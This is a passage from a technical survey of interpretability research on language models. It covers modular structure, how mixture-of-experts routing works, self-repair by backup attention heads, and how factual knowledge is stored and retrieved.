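To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention and MLP layer. Training pushes the pair to give the same predictions even when a text passes through some layers of one model and some of the other. A researcher can then find a readable part in the sparse model, change it, and use the bridges to carry the change over to the dense model.

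They tried this on a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse partner's signal for double quotes to resemble the one for single quotes, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to the signal for lines that end in a colon, such as "while True:", had a weaker effect. These are two chosen examples in a very small model, and they are better evidence that the two networks share some signals than that they share whole circuits.

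Building a bridge that covers everything a frontier model can do would be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues suggest building one for a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They also suggest training a series of sparse models, up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to learn which circuit patterns to look for in larger models. Even if this goes well, they expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they say that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

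## Modules and expert routing

A circuit too large to understand as a whole may still be manageable if it divides into parts that people can study separately. Neuroscientists test for such parts in brains by looking for a double dissociation, where damage to area A impairs one ability but not another, and damage to area B does the reverse. Researchers can apply the same test to a neural network, where two parts count as modules for two tasks if removing part A harms only the first task and removing part B harms only the second.

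Both halves of the test are necessary. If removing module A harms arithmetic but not grammar, arithmetic may just be more fragile, and any damage of that size might have harmed it first. That explanation fails if removing module B harms grammar but not arithmetic. Even then, a task can survive the removal of a module it normally uses because other parts of the model compensate.

Modules shorten a description mainly by reducing the number of interactions it has to cover. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts form ten modules of 100 that affect each other only as wholes, there are 49,500 pairs inside the modules and 45 between them, about a tenth as many. Someone interested only in arithmetic could also skip most of the modules. But modules help less if they interfere with each other in ways that need their own explanation.

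### Modules that don't line up with neurons

A network can be modular even if none of its neurons is specialised. Suppose one neuron holds $a+b$ and another holds $a-b$, where only task 1 needs $a$ and only task 2 needs $b$. Removing either neuron harms both tasks. But the neurons' sum depends only on $a$ and their difference only on $b$, so removing the sum direction harms only task 1.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such directions. They learn a matrix $Q$ that turns the activations $h$ into three blocks,

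$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,],$$

with one block for each task and one for everything else. In the strictest version, $Q$ may only sort the neurons into groups. In a looser version it may rotate the space, and in the loosest it may also stretch and skew it. They score the result by

$$\max\big(\min(\text{intended drops}) - \max(\text{side effects}),\; 0\big),$$

where an intended drop is the accuracy a task loses when its own block is removed, and a side effect is what it loses when the other task's block is removed.

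The test used ten small recurrent networks with 256 neurons each. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which to report. Intact networks were right 87% of the time on both tasks. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 51% on motion, about chance, and to 84% on colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The score is therefore about $0.31-0.04$, or 0.27. Sorting or rotating the neurons gave scores near zero. Removing the third block reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so a full description would also have to include substantial machinery that the two tasks share.

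Whether single neurons specialise can depend on the activation function. Saha and colleagues trained other networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks with no computation in common. With softplus, sorting the neurons alone gave a score of 0.59. With tanh, the score was 0.00 for single neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 with the least constrained kind of matrix.

The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers used Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. They trained $Q$ to place paraphrases close together in one subspace, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words close together in another. They then checked which new sentences were neighbours in each subspace. A score of 0 means that both subspaces find the right neighbours equally often, and 1 means that only the intended one does. GPT-2 XL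 scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning with the loosest matrix, and 0 for both with sorted neurons.

But this test involved no removal, so it isn't a double dissociation. In the same paper's motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well ($R^2=0.77$), yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Similarly, a subspace can contain information about grammar without the model relying on it to write grammatically.

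### Four domains in large language models

Removal experiments have also been run on much larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B. All were dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. The study used 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

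Each problem came with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The researchers estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right answer by

$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{altered}})\times\frac{\partial m}{\partial z},$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and the output depends on that response. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ran a different task and gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the altered version of its problem.

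| Neurons replaced | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Average over task pairs | 25.9 | 2.5 |

This is a double dissociation on average, though it is much clearer for language than for social reasoning. With their language neurons disabled, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly. Disabling neurons for physical reasoning led them to write well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

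The modules are loose, however. Han and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons two tasks share by the number in at least one of the two sets, and found 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. For sets of equal size, two tasks would share about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains, compared with about 0.1% for two random sets. Even related tasks therefore have mostly different important neurons, and the domains are not fully separate. Four labels would help organise a description of these models, but would not adequately describe each task.

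Some of the overlap could come from similar wording. GPT-2 provides a partial check, because it represents the meanings of words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Shared prompt formats may still contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template.

These results don't contradict the finding that neurons in language models don't separate grammar from meaning. Han's language domain includes both grammar and word meanings, so that division falls inside one of the four modules. Han's team also studied MLP neurons, each of which has its own activation function, whereas Saha's team studied the model's overall activations near the end of the network, whose individual coordinates have no special role.

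### How a mixture of experts works

In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers build a division into the network. Instead of one large MLP, a layer contains many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's activations $x$ by a matrix to get a score $s_i$ for each expert, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

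The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

For example, if four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k=2$, the layer runs the first two and adds 0.64 times the first output to 0.24 times the second. Some models rescale the weights to add up to 1. Every layer has its own router and experts. Training usually penalises uneven use of the experts, because routers otherwise tend to send nearly all tokens to a few of them.

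The designers don't assign topics to the experts. If training happened to produce one expert for medicine and another for law, researchers could read a list of modules directly from the architecture.

### What the experts do

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found little specialization by subject among experts. The study sorted MMLU's exam questions into nine subject areas and averaged the routing probabilities for each in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 64 routed experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. In the layers the paper highlights, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30% to 70.5% of the routing weight across subjects. The routers repeatedly sent words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to these experts, and technical terms to a changing set of others.

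When the researchers blocked the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model left many questions unanswered. They did not compare this with blocking other experts, so we can't tell how much of the damage was specific to the committee. They also read the router at the last token by default, where exam questions probably look much alike. But the exam format can't fully explain the committees, because their share in DeepSeek-V2-Lite still ranged from 12% to 66% on web text in ten languages.

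Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, studied what leads the router to choose an expert in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, four of them active. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted its selection, and grouped descriptions of the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one topic would have all 20 latents in one cluster. An expert's latents fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for latents chosen at random. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C code and to herbs and spices.

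The random figure assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would bring it closer to the experts' figures. The method also assigned each latent to at most one expert, which may have scattered related latents, but the result is still far from one topic per expert.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might mix topics in this way. First, herbs and C code rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference, much as features share dimensions in superposition. Second, training penalises uneven use of experts, so if a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

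Mixed experts can still be described, but the descriptions are long. A language model was given examples for 45 latents per expert and wrote a summary of when the router selects that expert. Another model used the summaries to predict routing on new text. For gpt-oss-20b, the predictions scored 0.49, where 1 is perfect. A lookup table of common tokens scored 0.30, and always answering "yes" scored 0.26. Covering all 768 experts this way would take about 35,000 latents, and the summaries would still miss much of the routing.

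*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives a more favourable picture by measuring how much each expert contributes to each latent. Most pairs of experts shared almost none of the latents they dominated. Broad domains were split among experts into subfields, such as Java and front-end web code. Low overlap shows that experts differ, but not that each has a coherent specialty, because two experts with different mixtures of unrelated topics would also overlap very little.

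### Smaller experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, used far smaller experts. Their model has only 76 to 84 million parameters, but each of its eight layers has 1,024 experts. Each expert is rank-one, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. The router places tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts closest in angle to each token.

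The researchers labelled each expert by looking at the ten words it promotes most. They judged about 15% to be clear specialists, such as one for European capitals and another for words like "before" and "after". Another 8% turned one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% handled very common words and fragments. The remaining 65% were moderately mixed, which contradicts the paper's description of these experts as "monosemantic by construction".

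Blocking one expert for time words lowered the probability of such words by 34% on suitable prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. The random expert is a weak control because the model uses only about a dozen of its 1,024 experts at a time, so a random one would usually have been idle. Blocking another active expert would have been more informative. In a better test, replacing a geographic expert's output lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts.

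The size of the experts explains much of the difference between these studies. An expert in OLMoE contains 1,024 neurons, whereas a rank-one expert is effectively a single neuron. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 latents per layer, or 4,096 for each of the 32 experts, so each expert has to handle many features even if the routing is perfectly orderly. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which routing becomes easier to interpret with far more experts, but note that such large numbers are inefficient and unusual. Using smaller experts also means there are more of them to describe. The tiny model has 8,192 experts, more than ten times as many as gpt-oss-20b has across all its layers.

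Size can't explain why one study found a standing committee and the other found mixed experts, because both included OLMoE. For that model, the results differ because the studies measured different things. Wang's team asked which experts receive the most weight on average in each subject, which favours experts that handle grammar and question formats. Lasy's team asked what distinguishes one expert from the others. A layer could easily have both a few busy generalists and many experts with mixed duties, and neither result supports the idea of one expert per subject.

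An expert needed for one subject, such as code, may also do many other things. Lasy and colleagues discuss studies in which researchers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, or switched its refusals on and off through a few experts. The largest model tested here is Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports expert-removal experiments with an analysis plan fixed in advance, and concludes that most of the experts' apparent modularity disappeared. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) instead studies specialisation in neurons within and across experts. Neurons may be a more suitable unit than whole experts.

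### Are the modules found or made?

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, into groups that are strongly active on the same texts. The method puts every neuron in exactly one group, which the paper presents as a simplification. It also allows no empty groups, rewards groups of similar size and uses a preset number of groups (5, 10, 15 or 20). These rules would divide a network neatly even if it had no modules, so the division is not evidence of modularity, though the groups may be a useful summary.

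Han's modules have better support because the researchers selected neurons separately for each task without using the domain labels. When they clustered the tasks by shared neurons, the clusters matched the four domains fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Subspaces need stricter checks, since a flexible matrix can separate two tasks in many ways. Saha and colleagues ran several checks on the motion and colour networks. Their learned matrices scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for matrices with the same amount of stretching but random orientations, and 0.01 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. In the networks with 11 tasks, the method also correctly did not separate tasks that share most of their computation. The subspaces in these small networks therefore seem to be real.

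Similar checks were run on image models but not on language models, so it is still unclear whether the method found modules in language models or created them. Researchers could fit the matrix again with shuffled labels, then remove each subspace and count errors of grammar and of meaning on new sentences. They should also repeat the neighbour test on an untrained copy of the model. Paraphrases often share words, so the untrained copy might also separate grammar from meaning. If it did so equally well, the separation would come from the sentences rather than from anything the model had learned.

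## Backup pathways and self-repair

Removing a part shows what it does only if the rest of the network keeps working as before. The best-known case where the rest changes is in GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is the one that DistilGPT-2 failed. GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits, the raw scores that the model gives to tokens.

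Wang and colleagues explained this with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. One group detects that "John" has appeared before. A second group carries that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two "negative" heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its score, perhaps because this reduces the penalty for confident mistakes.

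When the researchers removed all three name movers, the margin between the two names fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, did more of the copying. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while the others had behaved differently, such as by attending equally to both names. The researchers guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

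### Measuring repair

The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can calculate how much each head adds to a token's final score by itself. This is the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's score after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, removing it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss. If the score falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, which means that later parts relied on the head and now work less well.

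Repair can come from parts that add more, parts that subtract less, or a change in the scale of the whole sum. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured each of these in GPT-2 XL after removing the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name. The model recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 logits, negative heads supplied 0.32 by subtracting less, and rescaling supplied the remaining 0.14.

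### How much models repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. In one example, after they removed an attention layer, a later one contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

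Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B and several other models running on ordinary text. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Later layers partly made up for the loss of many heads, but the amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that one clear mechanism would explain all this.

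One mechanism they found is layer normalisation. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and no other part responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

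If the original score is 10, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the direct effect is 0.5, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. In many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The researchers treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

Self-repair can also occur because removing a head removes something that was cancelling it. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. This counts as 0.7 of repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of a removed head's effect. But the neurons involved differ from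 text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens. A short description could therefore be enough for the repair on one token but not for the repair across the whole model.

### Removing the main heads first

A backup that does nothing until it is needed is hard to find. Let $q$ be 1 when the main pathway is present and 0 when it is not, let $b$ be the same for the backup, and let the output be

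$$q + (1-q)\,b.$$

With the main pathway in place, the output is 1 whatever $b$ is, so removing the backup has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in every measurement of it in the intact model.

Their method first removes the main heads, then scores every other head by how much more its removal matters than it did before. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Given one known backup and one randomly chosen other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the method ranked the backup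 higher only 40% of the time, so it was not just finding heads that respond to any disturbance.

The heads it found carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.90. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on new prompts, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

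The method also needs someone to specify the main heads. GPT-2 Small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and each could in principle have different backups. Nobody would list the backups for every set, so a practical description would need a general rule for how the model responds to damage.

### Every removal is a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose such a rule in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that much apparent self-repair is a relationship that exists before any removal, and that the removal method affects how much of it researchers see.

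The value that replaces an activation may carry a signal of its own. Imagine a neuron with an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. Setting it to 0 doesn't silence it, because 0 is an even stronger sign of "false" than 1. The neutral value is 3, halfway between the two. Ahmad and colleagues measure this with a dose,

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $v$ is the replacement value, $m$ is the midpoint, and $\Delta$ is the other statement's activation minus the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 swaps in the opposite signal. In this example, setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement and +1.5 on the false one, so the same deletion reverses the signal in one case and strengthens it in the other.

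Replacing an activation with its average is safer but can still overshoot when the two activations are close together. This put 40% of sentence pairs outside the range from −1 to 1 for one of GPT-2 Small's name movers, and 8% for another.

Ahmad and colleagues applied controlled doses to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed the signal in those neurons and measured how much later parts contributed to the verdict. For a later part $r$, the contribution roughly followed a straight line,

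$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

A part with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is called a counterweight because it opposes the verdict more strongly as the main signal gets stronger, while a part with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the signal on. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers chose parts connected to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

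For one neuron in the Qwen model, the fitted effect on the margin for the right verdict was about $-1.78-1.16\lambda$ on true statements. The neuron lowered the margin by 2.94 when the main signal was intact ($\lambda=1$) and by 1.78 when the signal was gone ($\lambda=0$). An ordinary ablation study would count the difference of 1.16 as repair, even though the neuron still lowered the margin.

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. A straight line is only a useful approximation, because a curve fitted better and the response levelled off beyond −1. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the weights of the later part aligned with the output of the main neurons, which suggests that the slope reflects how the model's parts are connected and not only the experiment.

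Ahmad and colleagues then tested the circuit that identifies indirect objects. Of the ten heads that the dose could reach, seven followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were backup heads. The steepest slope belonged to one of the negative heads and was seven times as steep as the next.

The rule explains the negative heads well, since they subtract less when there is less to suppress. But the backups still provide real replacement, even if their response is gradual. In Gong's experiment, they already helped when the name movers were present, and they helped about three times as much after the name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues also don't rule out backups that are truly dormant.

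They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But they mostly swapped signals instead of deleting them, and swapping does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, so the two figures are compatible.

If the rule holds widely, it would shorten descriptions of self-repair, because one slope would cover both the intact and the damaged model. A dormant backup would need a separate entry specifying when it becomes active.

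### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on the same name task. When they removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits, the model with 410 million parameters recovered the whole loss and ended up slightly better than before. The model with 12 billion parameters recovered only about 0.12 logits. One reason is that negative heads subtracted 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model gained less when their effect weakened.

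The large model's backups were spread across more heads. One head accounted for 90% of the positive response from other heads at 1 billion parameters, compared with 34 heads at 12 billion. In a test that removed about 0.85 logits, the large model's other heads made up for only 0.07, yet holding the main responders at their normal outputs increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' responses may cancel others', but they have not tested this. If the trend continues, backups in frontier models could need longer descriptions and protect the output less. The evidence so far comes from one task with sentences built from templates.

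### What redundancy does to a description

Backups make a complete description longer, but a circuit can score well on the usual faithfulness measure without them. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its margin was within 0.1 logits of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. The smaller circuit did worse when the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, because the model still had its backups. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search found removals that left it 3.09 logits away from the model.

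Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads move names in other kinds of text, so a description of the whole model has to include them even though nobody removes heads in normal use. Only a description of the model's behaviour on a single input can ignore what would happen if heads were removed. The backup heads add length to the whole-model description mostly because it has to explain how the heads share the work.

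Redundancy is also one reason parts can be sufficient without being necessary. If two identical circuits can each produce the answer, a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and one who stopped after finding the first would miss the second. Testing combinations of removals, as the adversarial version of parameter decomposition does, can catch both mistakes.

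A higher-level description may not need to change when the backups replace the name movers. GPT-2 Small's method still amounts to finding the names, dropping any that occur twice, and giving the one that remains. This description also predicts a failure, which the researchers produced by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An even looser summary, that the model names whoever receives the drink, would not have predicted this.

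Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for studying models from the top down, partly because models are robust to the removal of whole layers. The three-step rule gives this argument some support, since it still holds when the heads that carry it out are removed. But the robustness can be explained in terms of parts. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, most of the compensation came from one attention layer and the late MLP layers, which a top-down account would not have identified.

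A model can also depend on a group of layers for a task even if it can do the task with any one of them removed. GPT-2 Small still did the name task well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP layer except the first. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, it could no longer do the task.

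## Stored knowledge and the mechanisms that retrieve it

MLP layers hold most of the weights in a typical transformer, and many researchers think they also hold most of its facts. A complete description of a language model has to list every fact that doesn't follow from others, such as that Hackergame, a Chinese university's hacking contest, began in 2014. But if the same steps retrieve every fact, that description might consist of a short program and a large table of facts.

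### Following one fact through a model

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a model has to combine a subject (the tower) with a relation (being in a city). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) do this. Early MLP layers add many facts about the tower to the activations at the subject's last token, "Tower". Attention carries information about the relation to the end of the text. Attention heads in later layers then copy the attribute that fits the relation from "Tower" to the end.

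"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" converted the activations at the last token of each subject's name into the 50 words they most strongly promoted. In the upper layers, nearly half of these words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. In about 70% of predictions, attention extracted the attribute, which is the last step of retrieval.

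Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already investigated where GPT-2 XL stores such facts. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one activation at a time. Restoring the one at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs mattered much more than attention outputs.

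They proposed that these MLP layers work as a key-value memory. One part of the layer turns the subject into a key $k$, and a matrix $W$ converts it into a value $v$, which contains facts about the subject. To change a fact, they computed a new value $v_*$ for the subject's key $k_*$ and replaced the matrix with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

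Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other facts small. This method could make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, and it succeeded on 99.8% of the facts in a standard test.

However, a successful edit doesn't show where the original fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) pointed out that such an experiment doesn't establish that the edited place was necessary, or even the best one to edit. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a teaching page from the group behind the method, describes later evidence that edits in other places can also change a fact, and that local edits often miss part of what the model stores. An edit might also add a stronger association without removing the old one.

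Retrieval also turned out to be less tidy. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the right answer. This fits the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate when an earlier layer is removed during factual recall. Geva and colleagues also found that the attention heads that extract attributes often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the retrieval mechanism seems to hold some of the knowledge itself.

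### Looking up athletes

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the enrichment step neuron by neuron. They gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Their results mostly matched the outline from Geva and colleagues, although the extracting heads retrieved an athlete's sport even when the prompt was about something else.

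The lookup can be simplified a great deal for names of two tokens. The first two attention layers combine the first name and surname, and five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons look up the sport. A linear function of the activations then gives the answer. This simplified model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

The simplest explanation they tested was that single neurons recognise whole names. A neuron could do this by computing

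$$\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael}+\text{Jordan}-1),$$

where each word stands for 1 if that name is present and 0 if it is not. The result is 1 only for "Michael Jordan". The third post in Google DeepMind's series on the project describes several findings against this explanation. Breaking the connections between the five layers reduced performance, so the layers were not working independently. If one set of neurons recognised Michael Jordan, removing any of them should affect every fact about him similarly, but across nine such facts the effects were almost unrelated. Most neurons that fed directly into the answer also relied on earlier neurons to combine the two names.

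Another explanation was that early layers scramble each full name into a vector unlike any other, which later layers look up. Scrambling would help because a neuron that only adds up evidence from the first and last names can't respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The layers did partly scramble the names, but information about the sport increased fairly smoothly from layer to layer. With pure scrambling, none of that information would have been readable until the lookup began.

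The team also found a neuron that was usually more active for baseball players, and removing it raised the prediction error on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in "External Links", so even this part had no single clear function. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team largely gave up on explaining the lookup.

The fourth post in Google DeepMind's series argues that there may have been little to find. In a task that requires pure memorisation, knowing the answers for some examples doesn't help with the rest. If many athletes shared a property that helped to predict their sport, the model could use it to generalise, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. The intermediate steps can therefore only be mixtures of facts about individual athletes. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and some value for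 each of the other athletes. A list of these values describes the neuron exactly, but it is another lookup table.

The argument is convincing for truly arbitrary facts. It limits how much of the lookup can be explained, but it doesn't make the result hard to describe. If the three sports were equally common, a table recording the sport of each of 1,500 named athletes would take only about 2,400 bits. Under ARC's surprise accounting, such a table would count as a full explanation if nothing shorter were available.

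Nanda and colleagues recommend treating these early layers as a black box and studying how later layers use the facts. That is reasonable for many purposes, but without understanding how the early layers work, it is hard to check that a list of what they contain is complete.

### How large the table could be

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store by training small models on invented biographies. Each person's birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits to specify. Birth city, university, major and employer added about 31 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li then calculated the fewest bits a model would need to recall these facts as accurately as it did.

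Across many sizes and shapes, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, but only 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold between three and four million of these biographies. Models without any MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter, so facts can be stored outside MLP layers.

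Allen-Zhu and Li's measure of capacity counted only facts of the form "this person's employer is that company". In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues counted all the information a model holds about its particular training data, beyond what it has learned about the process that produced the data. To measure this, they removed anything from which the model could generalise, and they got about 3.6 bits per parameter.

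A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 140 gigabytes. At these rates, it could hold the following amounts:

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Size | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts seen about 100 times | 1 | 8.75 GB | 6% |
| Facts seen about 1,000 times | 2 | 17.5 GB | 12.5% |
| Memorised data of any kind | 3.6 | 31.5 GB | 22.5% |

The table shows how much shorter an explicit list of facts could be than the weights. If the model were full of well-learned facts, the list would take an eighth as many bits as the weights, but it would still be 17.5 gigabytes long. This does not mean that the rest of the file is available for procedures, because storing the information took the whole model in these experiments.

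Real models probably hold fewer facts than this. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures to each piece of it as they did without the junk. When each useful text started with a special marker, they stored about half as much. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes.

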